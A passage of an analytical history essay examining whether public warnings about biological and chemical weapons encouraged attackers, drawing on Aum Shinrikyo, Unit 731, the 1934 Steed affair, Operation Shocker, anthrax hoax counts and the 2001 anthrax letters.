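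Danzig and colleagues saw no strategy in this and compared the leaders to children with new toys. Internal politics also kept the germ programme going. Endo lobbied for it from 1992 to 1994, apparently because his standing depended on it, and Masami Tsuchiya, a gifted younger chemist, was becoming a rival.

The 1993 anthrax attacks failed, like the earlier ones. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the material was a vaccine strain that harmed no one.

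Many accounts make the programme sound far more capable than it was. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, wrote that the cult had also cultured cholera and Q fever, and that the real purpose of its medical mission to Zaire was to learn about Ebola and bring back samples. Danzig and colleagues found little evidence for the Ebola story beyond a remark by Endo that the group might come across a patient. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* says the cult produced large amounts of botulinum toxin, although Nakagawa's tests on mice suggested it had made none. Even the number of attacks is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* repeats a newspaper count of at least nine, while Nakagawa said the 1990 releases could be called about 20 to 40 attacks, a single series, or no attack, because the liquid was not botulinum toxin.

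Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, described accounts of Aum's programme as a case of "the serial propagation of misinformation". He also attributed Washington's preoccupation with germ terrorism after 1995 largely to the programme's discovery. If he was right on both counts, inflated accounts of a failed programme helped persuade Americans that terrorists could acquire such weapons.

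### How the cult came to sarin

Tsuchiya said that Murai returned from Russia in June 1993 and told him the cult was in danger of a chemical attack. Murai asked him to work out how to identify the chemicals the attackers might use. Tsuchiya searched the literature in a university library and recommended sarin, a nerve agent, as the most cost-effective choice. Danzig and colleagues suspect that Russia's chemical weapons programme had caught Murai's interest, but they infer this from the timing of his trip. Nakagawa thought the work had begun some months earlier, which would make the trip less important. He also told the toxicologist Anthony Tu that Tsuchiya got the idea of sarin from a book about poisons.

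Tsuchiya gave a Japanese court a more elaborate justification. He said Murai had told him that any enemy of Aum would be a world-class army, against which conventional arms were pointless. That left chemical weapons, which Tsuchiya said people called the poor man's nuclear weapon. This public cliché may have made the choice seem more sensible to him, but he did not connect it with a warning about terrorists or with any American. His account of his motives also deserves some suspicion, because he was defending himself in court when he described the weapons as a deterrent.

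Nakagawa recalled that by August 1993 Asahara was favoring chemical weapons over Endo's biological ones. The cult tried twice to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement, with sarin. Nakagawa dated these attempts to November and December 1993, but *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) describes one attempt and dates it to March 1994. Endo insisted on spraying botulinum alongside the sarin in the first attempt, probably to claim part of the credit.

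On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto to kill judges whom they expected to rule against the cult in a property case. The judges survived, but eight other people died, by Danzig and colleagues' count. On 20 March 1995, members attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The immediate cause was a police raid planned for that week. Two days before the attack, the leaders chose to target the lines that ran past police headquarters, at the hour when officers would be arriving for work.

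One American warning did anticipate this attack. In December 1994 Kyle Olson, who later wrote the 1999 account of the cult, published a report on Matsumoto. He said that whoever was responsible must understand how devastating nerve gas would be in a crowded place, such as a large subway station. A Senate staff report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists credits him with the most accurate analysis of Matsumoto before the Tokyo attack. There is no sign that anyone in Aum read his report. The cult had its own reason to choose those trains, and by then it had been making sarin for well over a year.

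### Why reading was enough for sarin but not for germs

Tsuchiya and Endo both learned from published literature, but only Tsuchiya produced something that worked. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the difference to tacit knowledge. Bleek compares it to riding a bicycle, where a textbook can describe balance but the rider learns it only by trying and falling off. Danzig and colleagues compare growing microbes to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which people can learn only partly from books. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the launch of the first edition that a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

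Endo had trained on viruses but was working with bacteria, and each change of organism meant starting more or less from scratch. He also could not easily find out what was wrong. A chemist can check a product fairly quickly, but a germ attack could have failed for many reasons, and Endo blamed the sprayer. Secrecy made it hard to bring in anyone who could have corrected him.

Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the weapon, so a better-run group might do better. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that cults may be the organisations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere ruins scientific judgement. But Tsuchiya made sarin in the same atmosphere, under the same leaders. This suggests that germ weapons were harder to make than sarin, although Tsuchiya was also a more capable scientist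 than Endo.

Someone who believes a public warning that germ weapons are easy to make may try to make one, but the warning cannot give him the skill he needs, and reading will not get him far. Asahara reportedly came to suspect that such warnings were intended to mislead people in this way.

### Asahara's suspicion

Bleek writes that after the failures, Asahara concluded that the Americans had been "hyping" bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that might work better. Bleek's only source for this, given in an endnote, is Danzig's interview with Joyu on 21 April 2008. Japan hanged Asahara in July 2018, and no statement of his own on the subject has come to light.

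The Japanese edition of Danzig's report cites the same interview for nearly the opposite claim, that Asahara thought American comments on the risk of biological weapons were meant to keep would-be terrorists from pursuing them. This is probably an error in translation from the English. The sentence directly follows a passage about how repeated failures convinced the group that germ weapons were harder than Endo admitted, and only Bleek's version makes sense there. Bleek had also worked on the project, and he thanks Danzig for comments on his drafts. Still, the whole story rests on one sentence about what one man remembered another man thinking some fifteen years earlier, and the two published versions differ on what that thought was.

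It is also hard to find the American statements that Asahara could have had in mind. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, says that fears of chemical and biological terrorism had "virtually no public airing" before March 1995, and that Aum's attack brought them into the open. This is slightly too strong, since *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* quotes James Clapper, a director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, calling terrorism with mass-casualty weapons one of the "most nightmarish concerns" facing the United States, and cites a 1994 source. But Danzig and colleagues place Asahara's remark in their account of the summer of 1993, which would be too early for him to have meant Clapper's statement. Olson's report came later still and was about nerve gas.

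The remaining possible source is the American talk, from about 1990 onwards, of biological weapons spreading around the world. Asahara could have heard it in the news, but it was largely about states, and what a state's laboratories can do is little guide to what a cult can do. He may have made the remark after the Tokyo attack, when American alarm rose suddenly, though he was free for only a few more weeks. Joyu may also have misremembered when Asahara made it. By 2008 Joyu had lived through more than a decade of American warnings, and he was talking to a former official who had issued some of them.

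The suspicion does seem in character for Asahara. He blamed his election defeat on an international conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews. When members noticed foul smells from the cult's own chemical plant, he told Tsuchiya that the smells proved Aum was under attack. He could easily have blamed useless anthrax on an American plot too, whatever Americans had said.

Even if Joyu remembered perfectly, the remark is about how Asahara explained the failures afterwards. It does not show that American comments led him to choose germs, and the members' accounts of 1989 and 1992 give other origins for both choices. Al-Zawahiri, by contrast, credited the enemy's warnings while he was still trying to start a programme.

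### Could exaggeration waste an attacker's effort?

A warning could cause diversion, steering an attacker from one weapon to another that may be harder to use. Asahara suspected this. Bleek doubts that Washington was crafty enough to intend it, but diversion is possible even if no American intended it.

Diverting attackers to a harder weapon saves lives only if that weapon takes something the easier one needed. Money was not scarce in Aum, which Nakagawa said had as much as it required. Trusted people were scarcer, because a small group of leaders did most of the weapons work, and Tsuchiya sometimes had orders to help Endo with the germs. But Tsuchiya only joined full-time in September 1991, spent a year in religious training and got a laboratory in November 1992, initially to make drugs. He was making small amounts of sarin by the following summer, so the germ programme can hardly have delayed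 him by more than a few months. When that programme was busiest, in 1990, he had not yet joined full-time. The police scare stopped both the germ and the chemical work at once. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project did not prevent the September 2001 attacks either, since a large organisation can pursue several plots at the same time.

Aum also kept going despite its accidents. It changed agents, redesigned its equipment and moved to chemicals when germs disappointed it. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences for its early crimes and failed attacks emboldened it. Anyone who dismissed the cult because its germ sprayings in 1990 were harmless would have badly underestimated it. Officials who deliberately exaggerated would have to assume that attackers never learn, and that the false promise of an easy weapon would reach only people already set on mass murder. That promise might just as well attract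 people who had not considered mass murder.

A newspaper story did more measurable damage to Aum's arsenal than any false idea about germs. On 1 January 1995 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that investigators had found traces of sarin compounds near the cult's buildings. The leaders feared a raid and ordered members to destroy their chemical stocks. For the subway attack they had to use a hurried, much weaker batch, and Danzig and colleagues think the purer sarin would have killed more people. But the threat of a raid in March also set off the attack. The newspaper story was accurate and was about the cult itself, and it did not claim that such weapons were easy to make.

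## States that took up weapons after public alarms, bans and deception

Historians and journalists have linked a state's interest in a weapon to an outside signal in three cases: Japan after a treaty, Britain after a magazine article, and the Soviet Union after American agents fed it false secrets. Only the article was a public warning in the usual sense, but a ban also shows that governments fear a weapon, and false secrets can persuade a rival that somebody is making progress with one. Governments usually keep better records than cults do, but the key document in both the Japanese and British cases has disappeared, which makes it harder to find out why those states took up the weapons.

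### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Shiro Ishii was a Japanese army doctor who later ran Unit 731, a secret germ-warfare organisation in occupied Manchuria that killed prisoners in experiments. The story about him begins with the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that the agreement was part of the laws of war. It prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but not their acquisition or stockpiling. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

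Accounts of Ishii's reasoning differ. In a popular account for the Warfare History Network, Barrett writes that Ishii believed anything bad enough to outlaw must be effective. Nordmann (2008) draws instead on the historians Jeanne Guillemin and Sheldon Harris in *The Tyranny of Experts*, a dissertation on how states came to start germ-weapons programmes. In their account, Ishii expected the treaty to lead most countries to give up biological weapons, which would leave them defenceless and give Japan an advantage.

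If Barrett is right, the ban drew attention to the weapon's power, much as the British government drew attention to *Spycatcher* by trying to suppress it. In the historians' version, Ishii could have thought germs were a mediocre weapon and still wanted them, as long as nobody else had any. He also had a reason unrelated to the treaty, which was that germ weapons required no iron or other raw materials that Japan found hard to get.

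The timing fits either version. Ishii was arguing for a programme as early as 1927, and in 1928 he left on a two-year tour of Europe and North America, where he looked into other countries' research. The testimony for the Protocol's influence is much weaker. Tsuneishi, Japan's leading historian of the subject, writes only that "it is said" that the Protocol convinced Ishii (*Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, 2005). Ishii supposedly got the idea from a report on the Geneva conference by another army doctor, a Lieutenant Harada. Nordmann found that the report apparently no longer exists and that nobody has explained how it influenced Ishii. The oldest official document on Unit 731 that Tsuneishi knew of dates from April 1936, nearly eleven years after the Protocol, and the Japanese authorities destroyed many military papers when they surrendered.

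Ishii also had other possible sources. Johnson (2021) points out that Germany and France had state programmes before Unit 731 existed. German agents had infected livestock in the First World War, and this was publicly known by the time Ishii went abroad.

France offers a rough comparison. Olivier Lepick's chapter in *Biological and Toxin Weapons*, a history of state programmes before 1946, divides French research into an early period from 1921 to 1926, a dormant phase from 1927 to 1934 and a revival from 1935. The treaty may have contributed to the dormant phase in France while encouraging an officer in another country, but the dates alone are not enough to establish either effect.

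One officer's interest also fell far short of a national programme. According to Harris, nobody else in the Japanese government seems to have paid attention to Harada's report. Ishii got his laboratory in Tokyo in 1932, with the approval of senior army officers, and began experimenting on prisoners in Manchuria in the autumn of 1933. Japan's conquest of Manchuria had given him somewhere secluded to work and people he could kill. The Protocol may well have given Ishii a good argument, but it does little to explain why the army approved his laboratory seven years later.

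His forecast was wrong in any case. Of the seven countries that Nordmann lists as pursuing biological weapons between the wars, five had ratified the Protocol. Many governments had also reserved the right to ignore it if an enemy broke it first, so they had a legal reason to continue their research.

### Steed's secret documents

Henry Wickham Steed was a former editor of *The Times* who had worked in British propaganda during the First World War. In July 1934 he published "Aerial Warfare: Secret German Plans" in a monthly magazine. Steed (1934) said he had papers from a secret "air gas attack" department of the German War Office. The papers described German agents releasing harmless bacteria around the Paris Metro and the London Underground to learn whether an attack on the city above would reach people sheltering below.

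The magazine's editor admitted that he could not verify the papers, but he published them because he thought even a forgery would alert ordinary citizens to the horrors of modern war. *WAR HORRORS*, a news report of the time, says that Berlin called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity" and denied that the department existed. On 4 July, Stanley Baldwin replied in Parliament that the government already kept the vulnerability of the underground railways under constant observation (Hansard, 1934). General Sir Ian Hamilton, quoted in *MODERN WARFARE*, another news report, thought it "a bit thick to put it all on the Germans", since every general staff prepared for such things. He wrote that if war came, the blame would lie with those who kept telling nations that their neighbours had evil intentions.

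Steed's alarm was probably false in the form he gave it. *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*, a post on the historian's blog Airminded, summarises a 1992 paper on the affair by the epidemiologist Martin Hugh-Jones. He judged the experiments scientifically worthless because they lacked proper controls, and guessed that overenthusiastic students on a Berlin course in biological warfare had carried them out without government orders. In a letter about his first draft, Hugh-Jones (1991) allowed that the papers might be forged, "though I doubt it". He had sometimes wondered whether the Germans themselves had forged them, but thought their response too inept for that.

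Nordmann is more suspicious. The papers reported colony counts as exact as 1,124,781, supposedly made in the field by people too rushed to write in full sentences. Steed's executrix could not find the originals and believed he had destroyed them in 1939. Nordmann considers a German bluff and British propaganda as explanations but concedes that he can prove neither.

British officials still took the story seriously. Sir Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, discussed it confidentially with the Medical Research Council. Three scientists examined what Steed had published for the council and wrote that if a country did run such trials, they would look very much like the ones he described, which made the story plausible but did not prove it. The council's memorandum concluded that germ warfare was unlikely but that Britain could not ignore it, and the government later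 began stockpiling vaccines.

The evidence for this first step is better than any in the Japanese case. The officials acted after the article appeared, and the scientists discussed Steed's documents by name. Fear of German bombers is an obvious confounder, since Hitler had been in power for more than a year and many people in Britain believed he was secretly building an air force. But that fear alone would not have led three scientists to comment on these particular documents.

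The article at first led to defensive work. Nordmann goes further and writes that Britain, and eventually the United States and Canada, "quickly embarked on serious offensive BW programs" in response to the perceived threat. British scientists did test anthrax on a Scottish island during the Second World War, but by then Britain was at war with Germany and had much stronger reasons for the tests than an old magazine article.

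The dates don't fit the American part of the claim well. A US Army doctor, Leon Fox, had surveyed the possibilities of germ warfare in 1933, before Steed published anything. In 1939 another senior army doctor still thought germs were not "a potentially significant military weapon". George Merck, who directed the wartime work, wrote in *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare* that intelligence on hand in 1941 made the authorities take the danger very seriously. He did cite Steed's "highly sensational" article in an internal history in 1944, which shows that Americans remembered it as part of the background, but not that it caused their work on germ weapons.

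### Fear of a rival's programme

Steed's article gave British officials a reason to think an enemy might be ahead of them. Al-Zawahiri described a different route, in which the enemy's fear drew attention to a promising weapon. A government can think a weapon nasty and unreliable and still decide to study it, because being the only side without it, or without a defence against it, might be very dangerous.

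Governments often pointed to each other's weapons programmes. The British and Americans feared a German programme, and the Soviet Union said it was responding to an American one. The historian Erhard Geissler argues that German work in the Second World War was a response to what Germany knew of research in Britain, France, North America and the Soviet Union. Nordmann reports that other writers trace the German work to the four French laboratories that German forces captured in 1940.

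If they are right, a false alarm may have helped to produce some of what it warned about. Steed's story worried the French too, and they revived their research the year after it appeared. When the Germans later captured French laboratories, they may have concluded that they were behind. Each of these steps is uncertain, and France had many other reasons to worry about Germany in 1935.

How far Germany went is disputed. In May 1942 Hitler ordered that research be limited to defence, and an American scientific mission that inspected more than 70 sites concluded that it had been. Nordmann thinks the mission was wrong, citing a German army doctor's testimony at Nuremberg that in 1943 Hitler put Hermann Göring in charge of preparing for germ warfare.

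People who say they are responding to a rival may also have other motives. In 1942 scientists at the University of Göttingen were studying military uses of cancer-causing substances, ostensibly because they believed the Americans were too. One suggestion is that they made up the claim about the Americans and wanted the project mainly to keep colleagues out of the army. In Britain, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart called a rumoured German armour-piercing shell "a gigantic bluff" in 1932, but officers who preferred horses to tanks used the rumour as an argument against building tanks.

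True warnings could have little effect. By 1937 Western newspapers were reporting on Japan's activities in China, including medical experiments, and in April 1942 the Chinese government published evidence of at least five Japanese germ attacks. Nordmann found no sign that, as late as 1942, the American government or its intelligence services had paid any attention to the Japanese programme. An accurate account of the attacks seems to have had less effect in Washington than Steed's dubious papers had in London. British officials were already paying attention to Germany and air raids when Steed published, whereas American intelligence was busy with other aspects of Japan.

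### Operation Shocker

Operation Shocker was an FBI deception that began in 1959 and ran for 23 years. An American army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, pretended to spy for the Soviet Union and passed it thousands of documents, with the approval of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Many concerned a nerve agent that American scientists had failed to turn into a usable weapon, and were meant to make Soviet scientists waste money and years on it. Asahara suspected the Americans of this kind of deception, though Operation Shocker was secret and aimed at a superpower.

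Journalist David Wise's book about the plan, *Cassidy's Run* (2000), suggests that it may have backfired. Penguin Random House's description of the book says that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. *Operation Shocker*, a blog post on Spotter Up, identifies the weapons as the Novichok agents and says that Wise "implies" a connection between them and the ploy.

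Both wordings are rightly cautious. Spotter Up dates the development of the Novichok agents to 1971–1993, so the work began while the deception was under way. That timing is compatible with Wise's suggestion, but it would also be expected if the deception and the Novichok work were unrelated. The Soviet Union already had chemical weapons and was in an arms race with a country that had them too, so it had reason enough to want a better nerve agent without Cassidy.

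The stronger claim would need testimony from a Soviet chemist or official that the American papers reached the laboratory and changed what people did there. An inference from the American side of the operation is not enough. The opposite claim, that the deception succeeded in wasting Soviet effort, also lacks such testimony. This case has the weakest evidence of cause of the three, even though it is the only one in which somebody was deliberately trying to influence a weapons programme.

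The risk Wise describes is real whether or not it came about. A state with good chemists may learn from the papers only that its enemy considered the field worth pursuing, then abandon the useless formula and find something better.

### What carries over to terrorists

Terrorist groups seldom worry that another group will get germ weapons first, but some compare themselves with states. Al-Qaeda's leaders reportedly did so when they sought a deterrent against the United States. Talk about weapons that governments have built may matter to such groups as much as talk about what terrorists could build.

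Britain and al-Qaeda differed much more in resources. Steed's article contained no design for a weapon, but Britain could still assign expert bacteriologists to the question and pay for vaccines. Al-Qaeda had nothing comparable. A vague hint is far more useful to an organisation that already has laboratories.

Ishii found germs difficult to use as weapons, even with a network that had a staff of 10,045 by the end of 1939. Its attack on the Chinese city of Ningbo in October 1940 killed 106 people, which Tsuneishi considers a military failure given the risk to the bombers. In February 1941 Ishii told his superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". In 1942 Japan's own germ weapons made more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers ill and killed over 1,700, according to a captured medic, and the army's general staff lost confidence in them.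 A terrorist group that believes a warning about how simple such weapons are would be making the same mistake as Ishii, who was a professional bacteriologist with army funding.

The role of an advocate inside the organisation is the part of the state cases that applies best to terrorist groups. Ishii wanted a programme and used the treaty to argue for one to his superiors. Al-Zawahiri similarly used American fears to make his case to Atef. In both cases the outside statement probably influenced the decision through one committed person who repeated it to those who controlled the money. An advocate in a terrorist group has fewer people to persuade, so he can get a decision within weeks, as al-Zawahiri did, while Ishii waited years.

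## Hoaxes, imitators and attacks as warnings multiplied

The cases of al-Zawahiri and Ishii each show how one man reacted to one signal, so they reveal little about how people in general respond to warnings. The dose test checks for a wider pattern in which more warning brought more interest. The United States is the best place to apply it, because official alarm grew there almost every year from 1995 and two organisations counted what followed. The FBI recorded its own investigations, and Tucker's project at the Monterey Institute built a worldwide database from news reports and other open sources. Most of the growth they recorded came from people who had no weapon.

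### The anthrax hoaxes

The worldwide figures below come from *2000 WMD Terrorism Chronology* (Pate, Ackerman and McCloud, 2001). The FBI's figure for 1997 comes from *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999), and its later figures come from *Law Enforcement Response to Bioterrorism* (Jarboe, 2001), an FBI section chief's testimony to Congress.

| Year | Incidents worldwide (Monterey) | Of which hoaxes | FBI cases | Of which biological |
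|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 60 | 11 | – | – |
| 1996 | 35 | 10 | – | – |
| 1997 | 32 | 4 | 74 | – |
| 1998 | 153 | 73 | 181 | 112 |
| 1999 | 175 | 99 | 267 | 187 |
| 2000 | 178 | 58 | 257 | 115 |
| 2001, before 11 September | – | – | 100 | 67 |

The early years don't fit the idea that warnings raise interest. Tucker attributes the 1995 peak mainly to Aum Shinrikyo and to copycat attacks in Japan. Over the next two years Congress held hearings, passed a new law and paid for training, yet the number of hoaxes worldwide fell from 11 to 4.

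The big rise came in 1998, after three well-publicised events. In April 1997 somebody threatened the B'nai B'rith building in Washington with anthrax, and television crews filmed naked people going through decontamination outdoors. Cohen held up his bag of sugar that November. Then, on 18 February 1998, the authorities arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist linked to white supremacists, for allegedly threatening to release "military-grade anthrax" in Las Vegas. He had only a harmless veterinary vaccine strain, and Carus calls the phrase "military grade" meaningless. Harris's interest in dangerous germs predated these warnings. According to *Pathogen Security*, he had already acquired plague bacteria in May 1995, a case that led to new rules on access to such germs.

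Tucker writes that the first wave of hoaxes followed Harris's arrest, and thinks that sensational coverage of the arrest made anthrax popular with potential perpetrators. Other sources date the start of the wave much later. The political scientist Cole (1999) reports in a newspaper column, *A Plague of Publicity*, that there were fewer than half a dozen anthrax threats before October 1998 and more than 200 in the next ten months. A federal health report, *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* (1999), describes letters sent to clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee on 30 October 1998, followed by a letter and three telephone threats in California. So the hoaxes became common about eight months after the arrest and eleven months after Cohen's broadcast, a long delay if either event triggered them.

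Counts of incidents also exaggerate the number of people involved. Pate and colleagues counted 34 anthrax hoaxes in the United States in 2000. Nine were letters postmarked Cincinnati that arrived on 3 and 4 January, nearly all meant for abortion clinics. One Milwaukee man, whom police caught posting a letter, seems to have been responsible for another eight. Two senders may therefore account for half of the year's total.

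The counts also depend on how hard researchers look. Carus at first believed that only three of 12 terrorist cases involving biological agents took place in the 1990s. After more research, he revised that to 19 of 27. Of the 180 confirmed cases of all kinds on his list, 153 date from the 1990s and 137 were threats or hoaxes.

### Official warnings and news of incidents

Cole blames publicity for the hoaxes. In an index of the *New York Times*, he found seven articles mentioning anthrax in 1996 and 122 in 1998, and the hoaxes rose over the same period. But some of the 1998 articles must have been about Harris and the hoaxes, so the hoaxes were partly a cause of the coverage. His figures also combine officials' warnings with reports of incidents, which could have quite different effects. Pranksters can learn from warnings that anthrax is deadly, and from reports of hoaxes that a phone call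 can empty a building.

The year 2000 helps to separate the two. Officials were still alarmed. Cohen had warned in July 1999 that an attack could be imminent, and the administration expected to spend $334 million on defence against bioterrorism in 2000, up from $244 million the year before. Yet American anthrax hoaxes fell from 81 to 34 in 2000. Pate and colleagues suggest that the hoaxes had lost their novelty, so newspapers reported them less and hoaxers expected less political impact. The FBI's biological cases also fell by more than a third that year, and were lower still in 2001 before the anthrax letters.

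The number of hoaxes then rose from 25 in 2000 to at least 603 in 2001, according to Dolnik and Pate (2002), who updated the Monterey database. Their update included only political and ideological cases, so these numbers are not comparable with the earlier table. They classed 550 of the 2001 incidents as related to abortion, which again suggests that a few people sent many letters.

Much of the other activity that autumn came from frightened members of the public. Jarboe told Congress that the FBI responded to more than 7,000 suspicious letters and took an estimated 29,000 calls about packages from mid-September to early November. *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003) reports that the Illinois public health laboratory found no anthrax in the 1,496 environmental samples it tested. Seven years later, postal inspectors were still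 responding to 2,893 incidents in a single year, many involving white powder, according to ABC News' *White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money*.

So news of incidents explains the rise and fall in hoaxes better than official warnings do. The warnings may still have mattered, because they had made editors want stories about anthrax. Harris's arrest might have received much less coverage if the Defense Secretary had not just told the country what a small bag of anthrax could do. In *1999 WMD Terrorism Chronology*, Cameron, Pate and colleagues (2000) blame both the general fear of such weapons and the publicity given to each incident. They also acknowledge that American local news was unusually easy to search online, which may partly explain why 104 of the 175 incidents they recorded for 1999 were in the United States.

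Hoaxes are a poor measure of interest in the weapons themselves. In 1999, a high-school student in Elma, New York, who reportedly wanted a day off, used a hoax that got about 700 pupils quarantined for nearly ten hours. Live Science's *American Anthrax Terrorists Return* lists later culprits, including a Chicago prosecutor who left sugar in a colleague's desk and a Kentucky sheriff who used crushed aspirin. These hoaxers had learned that the word "anthrax" frightens people, but there is no reason to think they wanted anthrax itself. They still did real harm, since the emergency response to a single threat could cost as much as $500,000.

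Excluding the American anthrax hoaxes, the database has 14 biological incidents for 1999 and 13 for 2000. Actual uses of chemical, biological and radiological materials rose from 39 to 90, but most involved substances such as tear gas and acid. The dose test result is therefore fairly clear for 1998 to 2000. Threats became much more common as publicity increased, but the number of serious biological cases hardly changed.

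### What research on shootings adds

Criminologists and statisticians have studied imitation much more thoroughly in mass shootings. Many of them use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. In its simplest form the expected rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier events, and *g* describes how much an event at time *t*ᵢ still adds. If *g* is zero, the events are independent of one another.

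Towers (2015) found that a contagion model fitted American mass killings and school shootings significantly better than a model without contagion. A mass killing with firearms raised the chance of another for 13 days on average and led to at least 0.30 new incidents. A school shooting led to at least 0.22. At a rate of 0.30, ten mass killings would directly inspire about three more, or a little over four in total, counting those inspired indirectly.

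In *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, Boyd and Molyneux (2020) estimate the shape of *g* from the data rather than assuming that contagion fades in a particular way. They also distinguish between coverage that incites someone to attack and coverage from which a future attacker learns earlier attackers' methods, which is much like the distinction between interest and capability. *Social media affects the timing, location, and severity of school shootings* (2015) also reports a copycat effect, and finds the same pattern in a newspaper's database of mass killings from 2006 to July 2015.

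Clustering alone does not prove imitation, since events can bunch together by chance or because they share a cause. Even if a contagion model fits the data better than a model without contagion, that does not show that any particular gunman saw the news. Researchers still disagree. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026) cites a paper on mass killings whose title includes the phrase "social contagion or random clusters".

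Even if the effect is real, it begins with an actual attack. None of these studies measures what happens after an official says an attack is possible. The closest parallel among poisonings also began with a crime. Tucker attributes a 1986 peak in chemical hoaxes to the second series of Tylenol poisonings, in which someone contaminated a common painkiller.

Imitation also requires access to a weapon. Towers found that states with more gun owners had more mass killings with firearms and more school shootings. Someone with a rifle can copy a recent mass shooting, and anyone with an envelope and some sugar can copy a hoax. But such people could not make a working biological weapon in 13 days, and probably could not make one at all. The research on shootings is therefore good support for a link between news and hoaxes, but it gives little reason to expect waves of biological attacks.

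### The insider behind the anthrax letters

The worst biological attack of the period came from someone who, if the FBI is right, knew far more about anthrax than the people issuing the warnings. The first letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, according to the web page *2001 anthrax attacks on the United States*. The attack made 22 people ill, and five of them died. In August 2008 the FBI announced that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases for 27 years and with anthrax for 20. Broadcast warnings could not have taught him anything about the weapon, and he had the training and the pathogenic strain that al-Qaeda and Aum had lacked.

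Ivins's guilt and motive are both disputed. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The FBI says his motive was to save the army's troubled anthrax vaccine programme, on which he had worked.

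If that was his motive, the letters were a kind of warning, meant to frighten the government into valuing his work. Public fear of anthrax, which officials had spent years building up, would then have been part of the letters' appeal to him. Unlike in the mechanism Leitenberg describes, the officials' warnings would have made a familiar weapon more useful without making anyone newly aware of it. However, nobody has proved that motive, and five deaths would have alarmed the country in any case, particularly just after 11 September. Dolnik and Pate suggest a simpler explanation, that the hijackings prompted the letters.

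Leitenberg treats the letters as an outlier, which is reasonable for his argument about terrorist groups. But the letters still matter to anyone deciding what to say in public, because the people most capable of such an attack have the least to learn from a warning.

### More alarm, few new programmes

Warnings increased greatly after the letters. Senator William Frist said in 2005 that a biological attack was inevitable within ten years, and a senior homeland security official told Congress in 2008 that the capability was within terrorists' reach. By then the government had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since the letters. If American alarm had provoked al-Qaeda in 1999, the later alarm, which was several times greater, should have had the same effect on someone else.

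There is little sign that the warnings increased attackers' interest. Writing in 2009, Leitenberg found no indication that al-Qaeda had resumed its biological work after December 2001, and no publicly identified sign that any other international terrorist group had started its own. A congressional commission, whose other conclusions he thought alarmist, had concluded in December 2008 that terrorists' biological capabilities were rudimentary.

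This is a problem for his own thesis. In the same article he predicted that continued forecasts might bring about an attack "sooner rather than later". Nine years later, in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) judged the current threat very low for each of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Warnings may still have influenced al-Zawahiri, since a cause can have an effect once and then none for years. But the record after 2001 is strong evidence against a general rule that more alarm produces more programmes.

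A defender of the thesis could reply that al-Qaeda was still interested in these weapons but had lost the opportunity to pursue them. The war drove it out of its Afghan camps, an airstrike killed Atef, and Malaysia arrested the man who had been trying to grow its anthrax. This is a good explanation for al-Qaeda's leadership in the years just after 2001. It is less convincing for other groups, which had heard the same warnings but had never had laboratories.

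Secrecy is another possible explanation, since Leitenberg could count only what had become public. In about 2008, two American officials told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons. They gave no details and he was sceptical. Ten years later he wrote that no such groups had "materialized". A small effort could have stayed hidden, or a group could have discussed biological weapons without acting. Hidden interest would matter less than a weapons programme, but a warning is most likely to cause that kind of interest, and no database would record it.

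Vaccines, tighter control of pathogens and closer surveillance may also have deterred some attackers by making an attack less rewarding or more difficult. It is hard to tell how far these defences explain the small number of attacks, because the groups Leitenberg describes lacked basic knowledge of microbiology and would probably have failed even without them.

Dolnik and Pate point out that the 11 September hijackers had shown that terrorists could kill thousands without weapons of mass destruction, by means that were cheaper, more predictable and less technically demanding. Al-Qaeda's own experience supported this, since its costly laboratory work had failed and its attack with aeroplanes had succeeded.

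The dose test also has a problem, because the first warning somebody hears may matter a great deal and the hundredth hardly at all. By 2002 terrorist leaders had already heard of anthrax, so further warnings couldn't make them aware of it. If the first warning matters most, the quiet after 2001 doesn't show that the earlier warnings were harmless. It does suggest that repeating a famous warning adds little danger unless the repetition contains something new.

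All these replies explain why interest might not have turned into attempts. Anyone who makes them also concedes that war, opportunity, skill and the success of other weapons influenced terrorists more than warnings did.

### Chlorine, mustard and ricin

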